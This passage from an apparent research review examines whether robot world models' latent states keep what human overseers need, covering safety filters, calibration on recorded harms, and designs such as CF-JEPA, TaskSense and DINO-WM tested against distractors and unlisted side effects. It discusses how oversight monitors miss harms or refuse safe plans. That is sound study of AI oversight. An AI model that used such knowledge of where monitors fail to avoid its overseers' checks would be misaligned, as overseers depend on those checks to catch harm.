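Keon Woo Kim argues that extra information doesn't in itself improve a latent state, which should hold what its purpose requires and nothing that interferes. In Kim's view, reconstruction becomes a disadvantage when a model uses limited capacity on details that don't affect action. *CF-JEPA* similarly argues that LeWorldModel lets distractors disturb its latent state because it treats controllable and uncontrollable information alike.

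A tidier latent state could also help an overseer, because how the state arranges information can matter as much as how much it holds. LeWAM is one example, and the maze experiment is another. Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the true positions of the ball and the block, which contain all the information required. At the same calibration level, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% when it used the separate encoder's 20 numbers.

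Neither example helps with facts that the latent state leaves out. The separate encoder learned from labelled examples only to predict whether the ball is about to hit something. Its loss doesn't reward it for recording whether a collision would break the object the ball hits. An overseer concerned about harms that nobody has listed can't train an encoder on labels for them.

Kim's criterion can also justify keeping information that a controller doesn't need, because the criterion is whether a latent state serves its purpose, and overseeing a robot is a different purpose from controlling one. Kim notes that an exact belief state, the full probability distribution over everything hidden from the agent, would support good decisions for any reward defined on the world's true state. That belief state would serve an overseer equally well, but a state that is sufficient for delivering parcels might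 not.

### Missed harms and refused plans

Even if the readings omit something important, an overseer who knows they are unreliable can still avoid harm by refusing more plans. To measure how many safe cases this rejects, Mootz and colleagues divide latent states and actions into groups of similar cases, called cells, and suppose that a filter gives one answer per cell. If a cell contains nine safe cases and one hazard, the filter can refuse the hazard only by refusing the nine safe cases as well.

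The overlap is the share of safe cases that fall in such mixed cells. They prove that a filter of this kind must refuse at least that share of safe cases to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. With 100 groups of latent states and nine of actions, the overlap was 96% to 97% for the planner's latent state and 44% to 46% for the separate encoder. Finer groups lowered these figures to about 85% and 37%. The filters in the table refuse fewer safe cases because they can give different answers within a cell.

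Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off with a real robot arm and the opaque bottle of rice. They set each filter's threshold so that it would miss about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, the camera-only filter and the filter with an added touch sensor each let the robot pour in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 9 of 50 trials and the filter with touch allowed it in 30. Calibration made the two filters equally safe, but the camera-only filter blocked more harmless pours because it lacked the touch information.

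Another way to deal with the overheating wax was to change the training, so that the world model learned to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary camera images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 without the infrared targets. A probe still found little information about safety in the encoded camera images, and the filter intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than one with a real infrared camera. The robot had therefore learned that lifting the pan helps without learning how hot the wax was.

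Both remedies need examples of the harm. Kim and colleagues calibrated on 50 recorded spills, and Mootz and colleagues on hundreds of collisions. Neither remedy can be calibrated for a harm that nobody has recorded, and refusing every plan that might do some unknown damage would leave the robot unable to act. With a small correction, then, the argument's conclusion is that when latent states omit what overseers need, overseers will either miss harms or refuse safe plans, and for unlisted harms they may not be able to tell which they are doing.

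### Relying on a readable world model

Some AI alignment researchers hope for much more from reading world models. If people could interpret everything in an advanced system's world model, they could define its goals in terms of real objects, such as an unbroken vase, and not just sensor readings. They base this hope partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the most useful ways to summarise the world depend mainly on the world itself. If the hypothesis is right, different learning systems should arrive at similar concepts, many of which people should recognise.

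Critics reply that training also determines what a model leaves out. A system that drives a car has to represent heavy clouds, because rain affects visibility and grip, but it doesn't need to represent planes overhead. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the concepts a system learns would be easier to recognise, but the system would still lack concepts it never needed.

A more general system would need more concepts, and a robot that does every job in a house would probably have to represent vases. The experiments covered here use narrow agents, so they are weak evidence about more general systems. But as with value equivalence, adding jobs helps preserve information about an object only if one of the jobs depends on that object.

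Tools for reading a model can also add content. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, argues that self-predictive models lack the visual check that generative models provide, and that attaching a decoder or a language model doesn't fully restore it. A fluent description may come from the attached network's training rather than the latent state. Liu instead sorts the latent vectors of a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder into eight symbols, without labels, and tests whether the symbols differ between kinds of action. They differed slightly, carrying between 0.04 and 0.12 bits of information about the action category. Distinguishing two equally common categories perfectly takes one bit.

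Even a complete reading of the world model would not reveal the agent's goals. A robot can predict that the straight route will break a vase and still take that route, because its reward doesn't count the vase. This matters less when an overseer is checking a single plan, because the overseer can reject the plan for its predicted consequences without knowing why the robot chose it.

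## Designs that aim to be both robust and readable

Several designs are meant to keep distractors from disturbing the planner while leaving something useful for a person to read. Most were built to improve control rather than to make oversight easier, so their tests rarely include anything like the vase.

### Two models that share one picture

*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) introduces Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), a method that trains two world models side by side. The task model is trained to predict the reward, while the distractor model is trained so that its latent state reveals as little about the reward as possible. Each model outputs an image, and a learned mask combines the two pixel by pixel to reconstruct the camera image. Together the models must account for everything in the camera image, but the agent acts using only the task model.

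In the delivery robot's room, the distractor model would represent the television. It could also represent the vase, which gives no information about the reward either, but an overseer could still see the vase in the combined picture.

A forecast of the vase is less certain. *AD3* (2024), which adopts TIA's masks, gives the task model the agent's actions and gives the distractor model inferred "actions" that account for changes in the background. If the distractor model represented the vase, it could not directly predict that a planned route would knock the vase over. The reconstruction loss may discourage this placement, because the task model receives the robot's actions and can therefore predict the fall better.

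In Denoised MDPs, a penalty on mutual information limits the part of the model used for control to features that are both controllable and reward-relevant, which excludes the vase and the television. The method still reconstructs the image, so the rest of the model can represent both.

The evidence that these older designs are robust is mixed. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* reports that TIA beat the best methods of its time. But *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes Denoised MDPs as performing moderately and variably when distractors are present, which fits their low scores in the STARWM comparison. TIA also takes more compute to train because it needs a second world model for content the agent never uses.

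CausalDreamer is a recent design with a separate group for features like the vase, which the agent can control but which don't affect reward. Jha and colleagues start from a frozen network that compresses video frames, and re-encode its output into four groups, one for each combination of controllability and reward relevance. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and only the two reward-relevant groups predict the reward. On tasks without distractors, CausalDreamer's normalised score was 0.199, 14% higher than the original world model's. A changed background, the same type of feature as the television, stayed out of the reward-relevant groups. An overseer would want the same kind of evidence for the vase's group, ideally from an object that the agent can break.

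### CF-JEPA

*CF-JEPA* divides the latent state without redrawing any pixels. It builds on LeWorldModel (LeWM) and learns from images and actions, without rewards. Its encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, of which 128 form a controllable part zᶜ and 64 form an uncontrollable part zᵘ. Each part has its own predictor, but only the controllable one receives the action:

ẑᶜₜ₊₁ = g(zᶜₜ, aₜ)

ẑᵘₜ₊₁ = h(zᵘₜ)

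Two more networks try to work out which action the agent took, one from consecutive values of zᶜ and the other from consecutive values of zᵘ. Training pushes the encoder to help the network that reads zᶜ and to mislead the one that reads zᵘ. For the encoder, the loss amounts to

L = prediction error + α · (action error from zᶜ) − (action error from zᵘ) + 0.09 · SIGReg

where α is 3 or 10, depending on the task. SIGReg, the term from LeWM that keeps latent states varied, applies to both parts. The planner compares only zᶜ with the goal picture, so whatever zᵘ contains has no effect on the choice of plan.

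The distractors in the tests were coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image at constant speed and never covered the task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, first without rectangles, then with two in both training and testing. The inverse-dynamics model is by Ivashkov and colleagues.

| Task | LeWM | Inverse dynamics | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-part arm | 86 / 7 | 66 / 10 | 61 / 48 |
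| Pushing a T-shaped block | 96 / 1 | 83 / 86 | 78 / 87 |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 74 / 42 | 84 / 84 | 81 / 85 |
| Moving between two rooms | 87 / 33 | 99 / 98 | 95 / 95 |

The scores without rectangles for LeWM and inverse dynamics come from those models' own papers, so small differences there mean little. The larger differences suggest that CF-JEPA gives up some performance on clean images to gain robustness. It trails LeWM on those images by 25 points on reaching and 18 on block pushing. With two rectangles, LeWM almost stops working on both tasks.

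CF-JEPA's lead over plain inverse dynamics is less general. With two rectangles, it is clearly ahead only on reaching, where the thin arm takes up little of the image. With more rectangles, it also leads on two other tasks. With 64 rectangles around the block, it succeeds in 57% of attempts, versus 27% for inverse dynamics.

The cube task barely tests how well any of these models perceive the scene. Its success rate stayed the same even when the researchers covered the whole scene or pointed the camera away from the robot, because the low-level controller needs only a goal position. They therefore added a task in which the model has to infer the arm's configuration from the image. With 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA came within two centimetres of the goal in 35% of attempts, compared with 21% and 22% for the other two models.

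### What the uncontrollable part contains

*CF-JEPA* offers a hypothesis for why the model pushes the block better with rectangles (87%) than without them (78%). SIGReg forces both parts of the latent state to carry varied information. The clean block task has nothing uncontrollable in it, so some information about the block ends up in zᵘ, where the planner can't use it. When rectangles are present, information about them can fill zᵘ, leaving information about the block in zᶜ.

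Probes of zᶜ support half of this account. Training with rectangles raised the probes' R² by 0.10 for the block's position and by 0.07 for its angle. The model also kept its 87% success rate on clean images, so the improvement comes from what it learned rather than from the rectangles helping at test time.

The paper reports no direct test of the other half, that the rectangles went into zᵘ, such as a probe of zᵘ for their position, width or colour. It does show pictures decoded separately from the two parts in the reaching task. The picture from zᶜ shows the arm clearly, while the one from zᵘ shows only a blur. But the test images contained no rectangles, so these pictures can't show whether zᵘ would have recorded them. The model may have put the distractors in zᵘ or dropped them from both parts. The difference matters a lot to an overseer, who can inspect information the model doesn't use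 only if the model keeps it.

Even if zᵘ holds a great deal, it can't forecast the consequences of a plan, because its predictor h never receives the action and so predicts the same future for every plan. If the encoder put the vase in zᵘ, a decoder would show an overseer the vase in the same state after the straight route and after the detour. Training somewhat discourages this, since h can't predict the fall without the action and the prediction error would rise. But if the vase rarely falls in the training data, the error rises only a little.

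It would be much better if zᶜ encoded the vase. The planner looks for a state close to the goal picture, so if that picture shows an intact vase, a plan that breaks it would count as further from the goal. The planner would then favor plans that leave the vase intact, without anyone having listed it as something to protect. However, zᶜ isn't guaranteed to encode the vase, because the robot's own movement may be enough to identify its actions.

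Because the division is strict, the planner also ignores the timed door, which belongs in zᵘ. *CF-JEPA* assumes that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, and cites a person working next to the robot as a case that would require an extension.

### Pictures that show only part of the scene

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before the world model encodes it. It divides each 64-by-64-pixel image into an 8-by-8 grid. A small network scores each cell's importance from 0 to 1, and *TaskSense* multiplies the cell's pixels by that score, which darkens low-scoring cells. The encoder receives the filtered image and the grid of scores, called the attention map, so that it can distinguish a dark object from a darkened cell. The rest of the model is DreamerV3, except that the decoder redraws only the filtered image.

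Two additional losses determine where the system attends. One is 0.1 times the average attention, which favours attending to as little as possible. The other measures a network's error in predicting the last action from the change in encoded features. Without this second loss, attending to nothing could give the lowest total loss.

Islam and Huber tested TaskSense on six control tasks, with five training runs each, and replaced the background with a random video frame at every step. TaskSense scored higher than DreamerV3 on all six, with a mean of 490 compared with 397. Most of the gain came from the two-legged walker and the cheetah, since both systems largely failed at hopping and at swinging up a pole. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense had a lower mean than DreamerV3, 708 compared with 777, and its score for making the walker run was 474 compared with 724. Islam and Huber nevertheless describe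 the two systems as matching on plain backgrounds.

Judging by the STARWM comparison, random frames also make DreamerV3 a stronger baseline than sequential video would. TaskSense's results with sequential video are unknown.

This system can decode an image of each predicted step for an overseer to inspect, but the image shows the scene after filtering. The filter can darken even parts of the agent's own body. In the cheetah task, attention focused on the legs and suppressed the torso.

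The vase would probably fare worse. At 40 pixels it could fit into a single cell, and full attention to one more cell adds only 0.1/64, or about 0.0016, to the loss. But the decoder would also have to redraw that patch, and the vase provides little information about the robot's last action unless the robot has just hit it. The vase's fall also can't affect the attention map at the moment it happens, because the network sets the map from the previous latent state, before it receives the new image.

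The attention map may be the most useful part of this design for oversight. A cell with low attention shows the overseer where the model used little of the input, whereas an ordinary post-hoc decoder fills gaps with plausible content and doesn't mark them. Since the map depends only on the previous latent state, an overseer could compute it for predicted steps too. If a cell on the robot's route has low attention, the overseer knows to check that area with another camera.

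Islam and Huber also trained a version that redraws the full image. This lowered the scores less than removing the inverse-dynamics loss did. Training a model to redraw the full image may therefore do little harm to its scores, but the encoder still works from the filtered image. Redrawing the full image would help only if training on it led the filter to keep the vase.

### Inverse dynamics and delayed damage

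Ivashkov and colleagues do without a filter or a divided latent state. They take LeWM's prediction loss, remove SIGReg and add the error of a network that infers the action from two consecutive latent states:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · ‖âₜ − aₜ‖²

The second term prevents collapse, because nobody can infer an action from two identical latent states. Together, the terms also discourage the encoder from recording an object that moves at random, because such an object doesn't help identify the action and makes the next latent state harder to predict. The argument is weaker for distractors that move predictably.

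One of the paper's toy worlds, in which a triangle moved and turned, shows the effect on decoded images. Two versions of this world looked the same and differed only in whether the agent controlled the triangle's rotation as well as its position. A post-hoc decoder drew a sharp triangle when the agent controlled both, but when it controlled only position, the decoder drew a round blob in the right place, an average over all the directions the triangle might point.

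The paper doesn't test planning with distractors, but *CF-JEPA* does in its comparison. There, the method's performance held up well on three tasks but collapsed on reaching. The method also needs tuning for each task. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 30, and the best value for the two-room task made the reaching model plan almost at random.

The T-shaped block, which the agent moves only by touching it, is the closest case to the vase. A linear probe read the block's angle with an R² of 0.66, compared with 0.93 for the same model trained with SIGReg. A nonlinear probe narrowed the gap to 0.88 and 0.99. So the model records a pushed object, but less clearly than the SIGReg version does. It may have helped that the recordings came from experts who chose every push according to where the block was. A delivery robot's movements don't depend on the vase's position in this way.

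The loss does little to make the encoder record accidental damage, since the robot's own movement can already reveal the action. It does even less for damage that comes later. If the robot brushes against a shelf and a vase topples five steps later, the loss pairs the images just before and after the fall with the robot's action at that moment, which did not cause it. The same is true when the robot leaves a door open and the wind does the damage.

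An inverse model that spans several steps could do better. Two recordings might begin in the same room with an intact vase and end, the same number of steps later, with the robot in the same spot. In the recording where the vase ends up broken, the robot probably began by driving straight ahead, while in the one where it stays intact, the robot probably began by turning aside. The model can infer the first action from the first and last latent states only if they encode the vase's condition.

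Ivashkov and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that such multi-step models can recover everything the agent controls, including differences that a one-step model sometimes misses. The proofs assume a finite number of states, deterministic effects of actions and a limit on how many steps separate any two controllable states. The last assumption fails if a vase can be broken but not repaired, because no series of actions leads from the broken vase to an intact one. The proofs therefore don't cover irreversible damage, which an overseer most needs to foresee. A multi-step model might still record such damage, but an experiment would have to show that it does.

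The paper acknowledges that the encoder may drop information that later tasks need, and calls this "a feature rather than a bug", which is fair for a controller. It also warns that the encoder may pick up distractors that correlate with the recorded actions, for example if the robot's operators tended to stop when the television showed something interesting.

### A decoder trained on the side

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen, pretrained encoder, DINOv2, whereas the designs so far change what the encoder learns. DINOv2 describes each image with 14 by 14 patches of 384 numbers each, about 75,000 in all. A second network learns to predict how these patches change when the agent acts, and a post-hoc decoder turns the patches back into pixels.

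Keeping the patches separate helps both planning and decoding. In the block-pushing task, the planner succeeded in 90% of attempts with patches and 44% with a version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole image in one vector. The decoded forecasts were also closer to the real frames with patches, scoring 0.007 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, compared with 0.039 for the single-vector version. A forecast that wrongly shows a vase as intact could still score well on LPIPS.

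Zhou and colleagues also let the decoder's errors reach the predictor, and success at block pushing fell from 92% to 80%. They take this as a reason to keep the decoder and predictor separate. The result also suggests that, with the two separated, a developer can offer an overseer decoded images without hurting the planner.

The result is weaker evidence against reconstruction in general. If the researchers used their usual 50 attempts, the difference is 46 successes versus 40, which chance could partly explain. The result also comes from a single task without distractors. Above all, DINOv2 stayed frozen in both versions, so the decoder's errors could change only the forecasts, not the encoder's output. The test therefore doesn't show whether a reconstruction loss would damage an encoder that is still learning.

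A decoder fitted afterwards can show only what the encoder kept. DINOv2 has an advantage here because it was trained without the robot's reward, so its training didn't push it to represent a broken vase like an intact one. But its general features also expose the planner to distractors, because the distance to the goal picture includes every patch of the television. This may be why moving dots hurt DINO-WM's block pushing in the tests by Toso and colleagues.

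The proposed remedy, a small encoder that compresses DINOv2's output, suggests a way to combine robustness and readability. The planner could use the compressed state while a second predictor forecasts the full patches for the overseer. This design again uses a separate model for checking plans, but both models share an encoder and don't have to learn visual features from scratch.

### Labels for named objects

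When a model fails to encode an important object, a developer can also train it to output information about that object. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to LeWM that predicts where certain objects are. Unlike a probe, this supervised head trains together with the world model, so its errors change the encoder and the predictor.

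In their main test, the agent has to move a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball that bounces around by itself. Plain LeWM encoded the white ball but not the red one, the same kind of failure that Karmann and colleagues found with the bats in Pong.

The labels are bounding boxes, the smallest rectangles that enclose each object. A box b consists of its centre, width and height. If several objects look identical, the head can't know which to list first, so it predicts a sum that doesn't depend on the order:

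y = Σᵢ [ cos(Wᵀbᵢ), sin(Wᵀbᵢ) ]

where W is a fixed set of frequencies. A plain sum of positions would not depend on the order either, but it would confuse different arrangements. Balls at positions 2 and 8 have the same sum as balls at 4 and 6, while their cosines and sines usually differ. The squared error of this prediction enters the loss with a weight of 0.1.

With the head, the agent reached the target over four steps in 92% of attempts, compared with 1% without it. Over eight steps it succeeded in 62% of attempts, while plain LeWM never did. The correlation between latent distances and distances between positions of the red ball rose from −0.01 to 0.43. For the white ball it fell from 0.42 to 0.33, even though the head had labels for both balls. This drop doesn't prove that the white ball became harder to read, because the correlation measures how much of the latent distance the ball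 accounts for. On standard tasks, where LeWM already worked, the head raised success rates by only two to five percentage points.

This is good evidence that a jointly trained head can preserve something that self-prediction would drop. Adding a head doesn't always help, though. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, hazard labels barely improved the planner's latent state. A hazard label provides information about the block only in the few cases where the ball is about to hit it, while a position label provides information in every image.

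For the delivery robot, a developer could label the vase. A vase 5 pixels wide and 8 pixels tall becomes 8 wide and 5 tall when it tips over, so its box would show the fall. The developer may not need many labels, since reward labels on 2% of transitions partly recovered the patch in Pendharkar's experiment. But the labels have to include the vase. In most of their tasks, Zhu and colleagues labelled only objects that move, and a vase doesn't move until the robot hits it.

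A head preserves only what someone has named, but object detectors could relax this limit. Zhu and colleagues took their boxes from simulators but suggest that detectors could supply them. A general detector could label every object in the room, including ones that no developer thought of. A television's box stays the same whatever is on the screen, so labelling everything would add the vase to the latent state without adding the programme, unless the detector also drew boxes around people on the screen. Boxes would still miss harms that leave an object's outline unchanged, such as a scratched table or a shorted socket. Nobody has tried using detectors this way with background video.

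### The television and the vase compared

In the table, "by design" means that the training method favours a property, not that anyone has measured it. The last column lists what an overseer could look at besides the planned actions.

| Design | Television | Vase | What an overseer could look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA and Denoised MDPs | outside the part used for control, by design; mixed scores | also outside that part, by design | redrawn images of the whole scene |
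| CausalDreamer | a changed background stays out of the reward-relevant groups | a group for its type, by design | four groups to probe separately |
| CF-JEPA | plans well with moving rectangles; whether the uncontrollable part records them is untested | untested | probes and post-hoc images of each part |
| TaskSense | beats DreamerV3 with shuffled video; sequential video untested | untested | filtered images and a map of where the model looked |
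| Inverse dynamics | drops a randomly moving dot; collapses on one task of four with two rectangles | records a pushed block less clearly; accidental and delayed damage untested | probes and post-hoc images |
| DINO-WM | untested in the original paper; moving dots hurt it in one of two later tasks | untested | post-hoc images of predicted states |
| LeWM with a supervised head | untested | keeps labelled balls that matter to the task; an object that doesn't matter to it is untested | predicted boxes of labelled objects |
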